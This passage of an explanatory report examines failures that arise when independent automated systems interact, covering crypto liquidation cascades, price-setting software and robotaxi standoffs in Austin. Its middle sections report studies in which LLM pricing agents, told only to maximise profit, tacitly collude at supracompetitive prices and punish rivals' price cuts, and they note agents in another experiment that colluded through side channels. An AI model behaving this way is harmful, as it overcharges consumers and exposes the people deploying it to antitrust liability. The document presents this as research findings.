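3. That is below Chen's threshold, so X sells Chen's position. The price ends at $83.

The news caused a 5% fall, and the forced sales increased it to 17%. Nobody would have had to sell if the news had lowered the price only to $96. If there had been more buyers, so that each sale lowered the price by $2, the selling would have stopped at $93, after Ana's sale.

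The example also passes the third question. With only X's customers in the market, the price would have stopped at $91, because Chen's threshold was $88. With only Ben in the market, it would have stayed at $95.

An exchange can avoid selling into a falling market by having a backstop fund take over the position. If the fund can't cover the loss, the last resort is automatic deleveraging. As Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains, the exchange then makes winning traders share the losses according to a published rule. X might close Ana's bet against that of Dev, who had bet on a fall. No sale reaches the market, so the price stays at $95 and Ben and Chen aren't liquidated.

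However, Dev loses a winning bet that might have been needed for protection. If Dev is a market maker who owns coins on Y and bet against them on X as a hedge, Dev is now exposed to a fall in their price and may sell them. The rule would then have stopped the chain on X but caused a sale on Y.

### Cryptocurrencies, 10 and 11 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from about $122,600 to $104,800, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and many smaller coins lost a far larger share of their value. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that they lack the automatic trading halts of stock exchanges.

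By the usual estimate, exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. Global Trade Magazine's *Over $19 Billion Liquidated in Crypto Market* (2025) traces the figure to CoinGlass, which collects data from exchanges. The figure includes the full value of the positions, most of it borrowed, so traders' own losses were much smaller.

Even as a measure of positions, the $19 billion total is uncertain, and the evidence supports little more than a range of $5 billion to $20 billion. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counts just over $5 billion for the day, still about 17 times the recent average. Much of the gap may come from differences in which exchanges each source covers. Coin Metrics lists Binance, OKX and Bybit as the exchanges with the most liquidations, whereas insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* puts Hyperliquid first, with over $10 billion. Adding that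 to the Coin Metrics figure gives about $15 billion, which leaves some $4 billion unexplained. Outsiders can't resolve the difference from public records because Binance has stopped publishing its detailed liquidation files, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes.

Hyperliquid is the exception, since anyone can read its records of positions and trades. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses them to measure the feedback gain during the crash, apparently for bitcoin contracts only. The gain is how far each dollar of forced selling lowers the price, multiplied by how much more forced selling a given fall triggers. In the worst half hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%. A fall of that size triggered roughly another $19.5 million of sales, so the gain was about 0.2, far below 1.

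At a gain of 0.2, the loop adds only about a quarter to the original selling, which doesn't fit well with the popular picture of a chain reaction. About 88% of the forced sales after the crash began came within 30 minutes, which looks more like one steep fall crossing thousands of thresholds at once.

The backstop helped keep the gain low. It took over 63% of the positions that Hyperliquid liquidated after the crash began, and in the worst minute it took $576 million of $641 million. If all the liquidated positions had gone to market, and each dollar had moved the price by the same amount, the gain would have been roughly 0.5. In practice, each dollar would probably have moved a thinner market further. Hyperliquid also closed positions through automatic deleveraging, which *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts at about $2 billion across all coins that day, with the main episode lasting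 five minutes.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only one exchange. In the example above, X's records would show a gain of zero after Ana's sale, because the next person to be liquidated was Ben, on Y. Garcia Seuma says that the loop between exchanges remains unmeasured and could still have amplified the crash.

The links between exchanges also seem to have been failing. Outages stopped many traders from adding margin or profiting from price gaps, insights4vc reports. The coin ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance. *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* (2025), cryptonewz's repost of research by the news site CoinDesk, says that USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to 65 cents on Binance and set off further liquidations. A trader who had deposited USDe as margin would have lost about a third of its value even if the bet it supported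 hadn't changed. That looks more like a weakness in how one exchange valued deposits than a clash between rival companies' systems. Binance later paid $283 million in reimbursements.

In the October crash, forced selling inside one exchange fails the first question because it involved only that exchange's own system. Selling that spread between exchanges passes the first two, since each exchange had its own liquidation engine and the engines reacted to linked prices. The third can't yet be answered, because the tariff news would have caused a sharp fall anyway and nobody has measured how much the exchanges added to it.

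### The sell-off of November 2026, and whether AI took part

Rules also produced heavy selling in US shares on 5 November 2026. Leveraged exchange-traded funds promise investors a multiple of each day's market return. A fund with $100 of investors' money that promises double the return holds $200 of shares. If shares fall 5%, the holding is worth $190 and the investors' money falls to $90. The fund now needs only $180 of shares, so it has to sell $10 worth after the price has dropped.

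Morgan Stanley estimated that such funds had to sell $57 billion of US shares that day, the most since its data began in 2007, according to *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 金融界. Hedge funds also cut their borrowing sharply, and small investors sold heavily. Sales by each group could have led the others to sell more, but the estimate covers only the amount sold, not its effect on prices.

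The market also did not recover within minutes, as it had in 2010, 2014 and 2016. Later in the month the S&P 500 fell well over 5% in five sessions, and Kawa (2026), in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, saw no outright panic even then. Investors were reconsidering what AI companies were worth, which is enough to cause a fall. The November selling involved the same kind of rule, but there is too little evidence to call it an interaction failure.

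It is harder to establish whether AI systems helped to cause any of these crashes. The U.S. Treasury staff sorted traders by type of business, and Garcia Seuma worked from a log of accounts. Neither record shows whether a program learned its strategy or a person wrote it. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) tests a machine-learning model on the October 2025 crash, but a good result would not mean that such models were trading that day. The forced sales needed no AI, because a liquidation engine only has to compare a trader's remaining margin with a fixed limit.

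## Pricing programs that react to each other's prices

Pricing rules about as simple as a margin limit once raised the price of a biology book to almost $24 million. In spring 2011 a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on genetics by Peter Lawrence. According to Eisen's account, quoted in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011), Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping.

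Eisen followed the two prices from 8 to 18 April and worked out the rules behind them. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), one seller kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other kept its own at 1.27059 times the first's. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names the sellers as profnath and bordeebook.

Each round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book would take about 52 rounds to reach $23,698,655.93, the peak on 18 April. The end of the climb closely fits the sellers' pricing rules. Profnath's copy was at one point priced at $1.73 million. From that price, bordeebook's formula gives about $2.2 million for its own copy, and ten more rounds raise that to $23.7 million.

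Then profnath noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook's price became $134.97, exactly what its formula gives, so its program was evidently still running. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19.

Both rules made some business sense. Profnath's kept its price just below the competition. Bordeebook's 27% markup would cover the cost of buying the book from another seller if Bordeebook didn't own a copy. A reader commenting on Anderson's post described how a shop could list books it doesn't own at a 20% markup and buy a copy only when an order came in.

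If seller A charges *a* times B's price and B charges *b* times A's, each round multiplies both prices by *ab*, the loop's feedback gain. Prices keep rising if *ab* is above 1 and fall until they hit a floor if it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% have a gain of about 0.98, which would take a $100 item down to $20 in about 80 rounds.

Either seller alone could have stopped the climb in the book's price by setting a maximum. If profnath's price had been capped at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), a study of pricing by LLM agents, says that many commercial pricing programs offer such limits.

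The book's price is a very clear example of a failure caused by two programs interacting. If bordeebook's price had stayed at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and kept that price. The failure did almost no harm, because a used copy still cost $35.54.

### How a high price can last without an agreement

Someone eventually notices a book priced at $24 million, but a price that is 20% too high doesn't look like a mistake, and customers may pay it for years.

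Economists compare such prices with the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more profit by changing its price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both businesses would charge. Prices above the competitive price are called supracompetitive.

A small test market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, shows why sellers might get stuck above the competitive price. Fish and colleagues reuse it with larger sales figures. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. If A charges *p* and B charges *q*, the number of units A sells is:

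100 × e^(4(2 − *p*)) / [e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *q*)) + 1]

Each exponential measures how attractive a product is at its price, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The formula gives these profits per period:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

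Both firms prefer 1.92 to 1.47. But if B charges 1.92, A can earn 41 instead of 34 by cutting its price to 1.66, and B has the same incentive. This is why economists usually expect competition to bring prices down.

Suppose B responds to any price cut by charging 1.47 for a while. A gains 7 in the period when it cuts. In the next period, the best A can do is charge 1.47 too and earn 22, which is 12 less than if it had left its price alone. A single period of punishment therefore costs A more than it gained from the cut. If each firm expects this response, both can stay at 1.92 without discussing it.

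### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues tested whether software could find this arrangement by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of scores. In the simplest version, each row represents the two prices from the previous period, and each column is a price the program could charge next. Each score estimates the long-run profit from charging that price after those two.

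The program usually picks the price with the highest score, but it sometimes tries another at random. After each period it updates the score for the price it charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Because the rows include the rival's last price, the program can learn, without anyone writing the rule, to charge one price when prices are steady and a lower one just after the rival has cut.

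To compare results across markets, the researchers measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. If each firm in the table above earned 31, the profit gain would be (31 − 22) / (34 − 22), or 0.75.

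The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, although they had no way to communicate. According to the published summary of Calvano and colleagues' study, this held when firms differed in cost or demand, when the number of firms changed and when the researchers added several kinds of uncertainty.

High prices alone could just mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers also tested whether one program would punish the other for cutting its price. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both run freely again. The other program responded with its own cuts, and after this punishment phase both gradually returned to high prices. A program that had merely failed to learn to compete would not be expected to react that way.

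The high price is stable, unlike the price of the fly book, because the feedback gain around it is below 1, so small deviations shrink over time. A safeguard designed to detect sudden or runaway prices would never trigger.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely reveal how they set prices. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations, which could easily buy pricing software from 2017. The researchers had no record of which stations bought it, so they searched each station's price history for an abrupt, lasting shift in signs of automated pricing, such as how often the price changed. They treated the date of that shift as the date of adoption. Most of the shifts happened around the time the software became widely available.

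Stations may have bought the software because their local markets were already changing, so the study used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. Those decisions affect whether a station gets the software but should depend little on local conditions.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), reported that adopting a pricing program raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, and raised them more where stations faced competition. In a draft from January 2021, Assad and colleagues reported no increase for stations with a local monopoly. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted a program.

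That pattern is the most persuasive part of the study. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, it should also have benefited stations with no competitors and stations whose only rival still set prices by hand. An increase that occurs only when both stations use pricing software meets the test for an interaction failure.

The researchers inferred from prices that the software was in use and never observed it directly, so they can't show that it learned to punish price cuts. They also can't rule out that neighbouring stations bought it from the same supplier, in which case the vendors may not have been independent.

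### Speed alone can raise prices

Pricing software may not need to learn in order to push prices up. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) shows that prices can rise merely because one firm's software changes its prices faster than another's.

In the test market above, suppose one firm sets its price once a week and the other can respond within minutes. The fast firm will spend nearly the whole week charging its most profitable response to the slow firm's price, whatever that price is. The slow firm therefore has less reason to cut its price, because the fast firm will follow and take back many of the customers, and more reason to raise it, because the fast firm will raise its price too.

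By the formula, the slow firm does best by charging about 1.63, and the fast firm's best reply is about 1.54. Both prices are above 1.47. The slow firm earns about 24 and the fast firm about 29, compared with 22 each when they move at the same speed. Neither firm threatens or punishes the other, and both programs could be a few lines long.

A difference in speed doesn't explain the German results very well, since it should have raised margins even when only one of two stations adopted pricing software. But two fast stations can also keep prices high with a simple rule of matching each other's cuts before many drivers notice, because cutting then wins almost no customers. So the German study is decent evidence that pricing programs soften competition by reacting to each other, but much weaker evidence that they learn to do it.

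### Language models that set prices

A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets and needs a long, costly training period. LLMs are already trained and can follow instructions in ordinary English. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

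Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. Each run put two agents based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in the test market for 300 periods. Each period, an agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods. It then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price.

The researchers asked for the highest possible long-run profit. They didn't provide the demand formula or suggest punishing a rival, and they didn't tell either agent that its competitor was software. The agents could communicate only through their prices. (In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, models with other ways to communicate used them to collude.)

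The researchers compared two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The profit-focused instructions led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

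It is hard to call either text an instruction to collude. The agents also didn't need the hint about undercutting. In a separate check, the researchers asked agents with either set of instructions whether pricing below the competitor would sell more, and the agents answered yes all 20 times.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues studied the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by nearly the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but a single sentence has only a small effect.

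The punishment was mild. In runs with the profit-focused instructions, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period. If the rival kept its price down, the response would eventually reach about 2 cents, by those estimates. A response that small shouldn't deter a firm that calculates its profits. By the formula, a firm that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would still earn about 39 per period instead of 34. Agents might react more strongly to a large cut than these averages indicate, but their reluctance to cut prices seems to matter more than actual retaliation.

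In another of the study's experiments, the researchers paired an agent given the profit-focused instructions with one given the undercutting instructions. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent charged less than the other and earned more. A seller could therefore have profited by changing a few lines of its prompt.

### Newer models and different instructions

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer and better model than GPT-4, using the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 for a monopoly, which gives a profit gain of 0.43.

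The newer model colluded less successfully than GPT-4, whose profits with the same instructions were close to the monopoly level. Its gain was even below the 0.55 that GPT-4 reached with the undercutting instructions. A few poor runs seem to have pulled the average down, since the median profit gives a gain of 0.60. In a 2025 follow-up paper, the same researchers and two colleagues also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series.

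The behaviour also appears in other kinds of markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents that chose how much of several products to sell, instead of setting prices, divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also tried auctions, where the equivalent of a high price is a low bid. Agents often bid well below what the item was worth to them when their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits, but bid nearly its full value when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

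Telling the agents to value early profits more barely changed their prices, although in theory it should make price cuts more tempting. When Fish and colleagues added such a line to the undercutting instructions, the average price went from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' notes became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more.

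Directly asking agents to avoid collusion worked far better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which used "patient" agents that give heavy weight to future profits. Two patient agents based on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, raised prices by 57%, while agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 raised them by 22%. When the GPT-5-mini agents were told to avoid collusion, but not how, their prices ended up 29% below the competitive level.

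Both GPT-5-mini results are strange. The study's figures imply the usual competitive price of 1.47, so a 57% increase means about 2.3. If the rest of the market was also the usual one, that is far above the price a monopolist would choose, so the agents were hurting their own profits, which an effective cartel would avoid. With a one-sentence instruction not to collude, the price was about 1.04. Each unit probably cost 1 to make, so the agents earned almost nothing.

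The study also paired models of different sizes to test whether variety would prevent collusion, but the size difference alone had no meaningful effect. This is discouraging because competing firms may well end up using larger and smaller versions of similar models.

### Objections to the simulations

Critics have doubted from the start that results like these would carry over to real markets. Two of their main objections to Q-learning, according to Fish and colleagues, are that it takes too long and that competitors can exploit it.

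A pricing program that learns by trial and error would take years to learn in a real market. If two firms can each choose among 15 prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the program's table needs a score for each of the 15 prices in every situation, or 3,375 entries. A program that changes its price once a day would need more than nine years to try each entry once, and it has to try them many times. By then the market would have changed. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learned about a simulated rival might not apply to the real one.

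This objection is much weaker now, because the GPT-4 agents reached high prices within a few hundred periods without special training. Thomas Klein, an economist who showed that Q-learning programs can collude, warned in 2020 that advances in AI might remove such practical limits sooner than expected.

The second objection is stronger. A rival that understands how a program learns can exploit it, and the undercutting agent's higher profits show that LLMs can be exploited this way too. If sellers keep adjusting their software to earn more, some should discover undercutting, and prices should fall. But human managers don't always undercut. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and overestimated how much they would gain.

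A broader complaint is that the markets in these experiments are artificial. Most have two firms, each selling one product, and a demand formula that never changes. Details can also matter a great deal. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that telling Q-learning programs that customers buy less at higher prices could greatly change the outcome. Fish and colleagues' results stayed similar when they varied demand at random or made one firm's product better than the other's, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many complexities of real ones.

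Data on actual firms provide only limited evidence. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. But firms with growing markups may have had more money to spend on AI. The simulations show that independent pricing programs can settle on high prices without being told to. How often this happens in real markets is still unknown, and the best evidence that it does happen there comes from the German petrol stations.

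### When competitors use the same software

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software involves a different mechanism. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to American landlords. It is the largest supplier of such software for apartment buildings, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which sets out the US government's case against the company and the settlement terms.

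Two of RealPage's products collected confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage used the pooled data to train its models and recommend rents for individual apartments. The government also alleged that rules called "guardrails" overrode the models in ways that tended to raise rents, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings about the software. According to the complaint, RealPage and its customers described the effect as a rising tide that raises all ships.

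Even if everything in the complaint is true, this wouldn't be an interaction failure between vendors, because one company designed the software that many landlords used. The landlords' programs didn't have to respond to one another's prices, since their recommendations were already based on the same models and confidential data. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. It resembles a common-mode failure, except that the government alleged the software was designed to align prices.

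The problem is easier to investigate and fix when companies use a single supplier. Regulators had one company to sue and one set of products to change. They also had contracts, meetings and marketing language to examine, which two independent Q-learning programs would not produce.

Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages in its settlement with the government. Landlords also don't have to follow RealPage's recommendations. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises evidence that the software makes rents respond more quickly to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. Some economic models suggest that better forecasts could help break up a cartel by showing each member when cheating would be most profitable.

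### Where US law stands

The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The company agreed to settle that November, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms are:

- RealPage's software generally can't use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent. The main exception is for landlords without enough history of their own, who can borrow data from a property in a different metropolitan area.
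- RealPage can train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease.
- Its existing models can't distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on confidential data can't distinguish between areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. If they let the software accept prices automatically, each must choose its own settings.
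- Any limits on how far a rent can change must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years.

Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

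Other cases continue. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay $7 million to settle with nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The states dispute RealPage's argument that its deal with the federal government leaves them with nothing to pursue, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A trial in the District of Columbia's case might have produced a ruling on the merits, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

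None of these settlements resolves whether competitors may use separate programs that only watch each other's public prices. The government sued mainly under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law that bans agreements to restrain trade, alleging agreements to share confidential data and to use RealPage's software to align rents. Competitors that use independent pricing programs may have made no agreement. The settlement also lets RealPage's software use publicly available information, so its terms would not stop two landlords' programs from learning to keep rents high by watching each other's advertisements.

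Klein considers this the type of algorithmic collusion that existing enforcement is least able to handle, partly because a business may not know what strategy its software has learned. Prosecutors have signalled that they won't be persuaded by a claim of ignorance. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He was warning companies about how they should supervise their software, and his statement doesn't create a new offence.

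Regulating the instructions that firms give to LLMs would also be difficult. Fish and colleagues' profit-focused prompt looks innocent, and a merchant would have learned nothing useful by asking the model about collusion, since ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether its pricing help would lead to it. Telling the model explicitly not to collude appears to work, at least with GPT-5-mini, but a seller would have little reason to keep that instruction if profits nearly vanished.

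Antitrust law may make the problem harder to detect. Fish and colleagues quote advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn that companies should not publicly disclose any information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. A company that follows this advice can't easily tell a rival how its program reacts to price changes, even if both only want to find out whether their programs are pushing prices up.

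## Robotaxis that block each other

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, affect each other by taking up road space rather than by changing prices. If two need the same gap between parked cars, one has to wait, and their makers may never have agreed on which one.

Austin, Texas, is the best place to look for such meetings because three companies carry passengers there. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, started paid rides in March 2025 and runs about 250 cars over 140 square miles. Amazon's Zoox arrived in March 2026 with a box-shaped vehicle that mostly serves the city centre. Tesla already had robotaxis in Austin when it opened its Cybercab to the public there in early September 2026. Most of these details come from 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a short item on a Chinese news portal, which describes Austin as the only city in the world where all three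 services operate. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so a passenger can't take over if it gets stuck.

The number of Teslas driving themselves around Austin on a given day is harder for outsiders to determine. More than 1,000 vehicles were registered to Tesla's Texas service by late October, but Motor1 reported that only 14 Teslas were running without human supervision in June, before the Cybercab launched.

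Other cities are starting to look similar. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reports that Zoox was competing with Waymo there in September 2026. Waymo had reached 11 major US cities by August, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* mentions a recall of 3,900 cars, which gives a rough idea of the size of Waymo's national fleet.

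Encounters between rival companies' robotaxis should grow faster than the fleets. With 250 Waymos and, say, 100 Cybercabs on the same streets, 250 × 100 = 25,000 pairs could meet. Doubling both fleets would raise the number of pairs to 100,000.

### Three meetings in Austin

In October 2026 pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab stuck on a narrow Austin street with parked cars along both sides. The Waymo and the Zoox had come face to face, and the Cybercab was caught in the standoff. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported that, according to the person who shot the video, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to back up to make room. The Cybercab went back and forth several times, but the street stayed blocked.

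It is unknown how long the standoff lasted or how it ended, and 凤凰网 quotes none of the three companies. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post about the same three makes of car, adds only that "duels" between two robotaxis had happened before. Local news organisations don't seem to have covered the standoff. Austin's incident records might provide some of the missing details.

It is unclear where the Cybercab stood, which matters because if it was behind the Zoox, its reversing could have helped only if the Zoox then reversed too. It is also unclear whether all three cars were working properly. 凤凰网 calls the standoff a structural problem rather than a simple malfunction, because cars from different companies can't negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but a video isn't enough to establish it, since from the pavement a Waymo with a faulty sensor might look just like one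 that was driving as designed.

The answers to the three questions still suggest that the standoff was an interaction failure. It involved three vendors, and at least the Cybercab seems to have moved in response to the others. The third question is usually the hardest to answer, but it is easy here because any of the three cars would presumably have driven straight down an otherwise empty street.

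The November case is less clear. On 3 November 2026 Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted a photo of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, whose screen still read "Arriving soon". A second photo, taken from the street, shows another Waymo waiting right behind the Cybercab. According to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026), Dowling wrote that the first Waymo had "turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane".

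If Dowling is right, the trouble began with one car's driving error, and a human driver in the Cybercab's place would have been boxed in as well. The front Waymo couldn't go forward until the Cybercab moved, the Cybercab couldn't move until one of the Waymos did, and the rear Waymo was waiting for the Cybercab. Waymo could have ended the standoff without Tesla's help by backing up either of its cars. Alvarez doesn't include comment from either company or report how the standoff ended, and still photos can't show whether any of the cars tried to move.

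The third meeting, in February 2026, ended without a collision. A video shows a Waymo apparently crossing the yellow centre line as it turns onto a road, and a driverless Tesla swerving to avoid it. The passenger who posted the video, a Tesla influencer, said the Waymo had come out at "a steeper angle than expected" and credited the Tesla with spotting it early. Waymo had not replied to a request for comment when Shaikh reported the incident in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (2026). It isn't clear how close the cars came, or whether the Waymo's software reacted to the Tesla at all. If anything, the video is slight evidence that one company's car can cope with another's mistake without the two communicating.

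All three cases come from social media, where people post what is odd or funny. Waymos and Teslas must pass each other in Austin every day without trouble, and nobody posts those encounters. Some short standoffs probably go unfilmed too. The cases show that rival robotaxis do get in each other's way, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

### Collisions in the federal crash reports

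Nobody appears to have published a count of crashes between different companies' automated cars. Collisions should be easier to count because companies must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, but such a count is hard to produce from these reports.

Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent list built from the federal data, had 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers up to July 2026. It includes crashes of ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, such as one involving a Tesla travelling at 73 mph. For each crash it gives the month, the place and the reporting company's vehicle and speed, but has no column for the other party, which a researcher would have to look for in the written accounts.

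Those accounts vary in detail. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-15722* describes a car that ran into the back of a stopped Zoox in Austin only as "a passenger car (Vehicle 2)". It is clear that a person was driving the car because the driver inspected the damage afterwards, but other accounts may contain no such clue. Tesla redacts so much of its reports that they offer almost no insight into most of its crashes, according to an analysis by the news site Electrek, cited by TechSpot. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, also warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

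A crash between a Waymo and a Tesla should produce a report from each company, so heavy redaction by one wouldn't necessarily hide it. News coverage doesn't seem to include such a crash either. This is mildly reassuring, but it falls far short of showing that none has happened.

Cars from the same company have crashed into each other. Waymo (2025) notes that one federal report covers a crash between two of its own vehicles, one of which was legally parked. The crash takes up two rows in Waymo's published data, so a simple row count would include it twice.

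### How two polite cars get stuck

When two vehicles meet on a narrow stretch of road, one driver usually waits while the other goes. In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco met an oncoming van on a narrow road with parked cars on both sides. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11955*, the Waymo stopped to let the van through, but the two collided as the van was passing. No injuries were reported.

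If both wait, the result is a deadlock, in which each party waits for another to move and none does. If both go, find the way blocked, back up and try again, the result is a livelock, in which the parties keep moving in response to each other but none makes progress. This happens to people in corridors when both keep stepping to the same side. 凤凰网 calls the October standoff a deadlock, but the account of the Cybercab going back and forth sounds more like a livelock.

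A small model covers both. Suppose two cars face each other across a gap that fits only one. In each round, each car independently advances with probability *p* and otherwise holds back. The standoff ends if exactly one advances. That can happen in two ways (the first car goes and the second holds back, or the reverse), and each has probability *p*(1 − *p*). So:

chance of ending in a given round = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

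average number of rounds = 1 / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

If each car independently moves with probability *p* = 0.5 in each round, the chance that exactly one moves is 0.5, and the standoff takes two rounds on average. If *p* is 0.05, that chance is 0.095 and the standoff takes about ten and a half rounds on average, because neither car moves in about 90% of rounds.

Some standoffs also last much longer than the average. With *p* at 0.05, about one in seven is still going after 20 rounds, because 0.905²⁰ is about 0.14. If a round takes five seconds, those cars have blocked the street for at least 100 seconds. With *p* at 0.5, fewer than one in 900,000 standoffs would last that long.

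If three cars meet, as in Austin, and only one can move through at a time, exactly one advances with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The other two are then still in a standoff, which takes as long to resolve as any other between two cars.

| Chance of advancing (*p*) | Two cars: average rounds | Three cars: average rounds until the first gets through | Three cars: average rounds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
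| 0.05 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 17.9 |
| 0.33 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 140 | 151 |

When the cars are very cautious, the first one gets through sooner with three cars than with two, because there are more cars that might go. Getting all of them through still takes much longer. When two cars meet, very assertive ones do no worse than very cautious ones, although they get stuck in a livelock instead of a deadlock. When three very assertive cars meet, they rarely get through, because two of them almost never hold back at the same moment.

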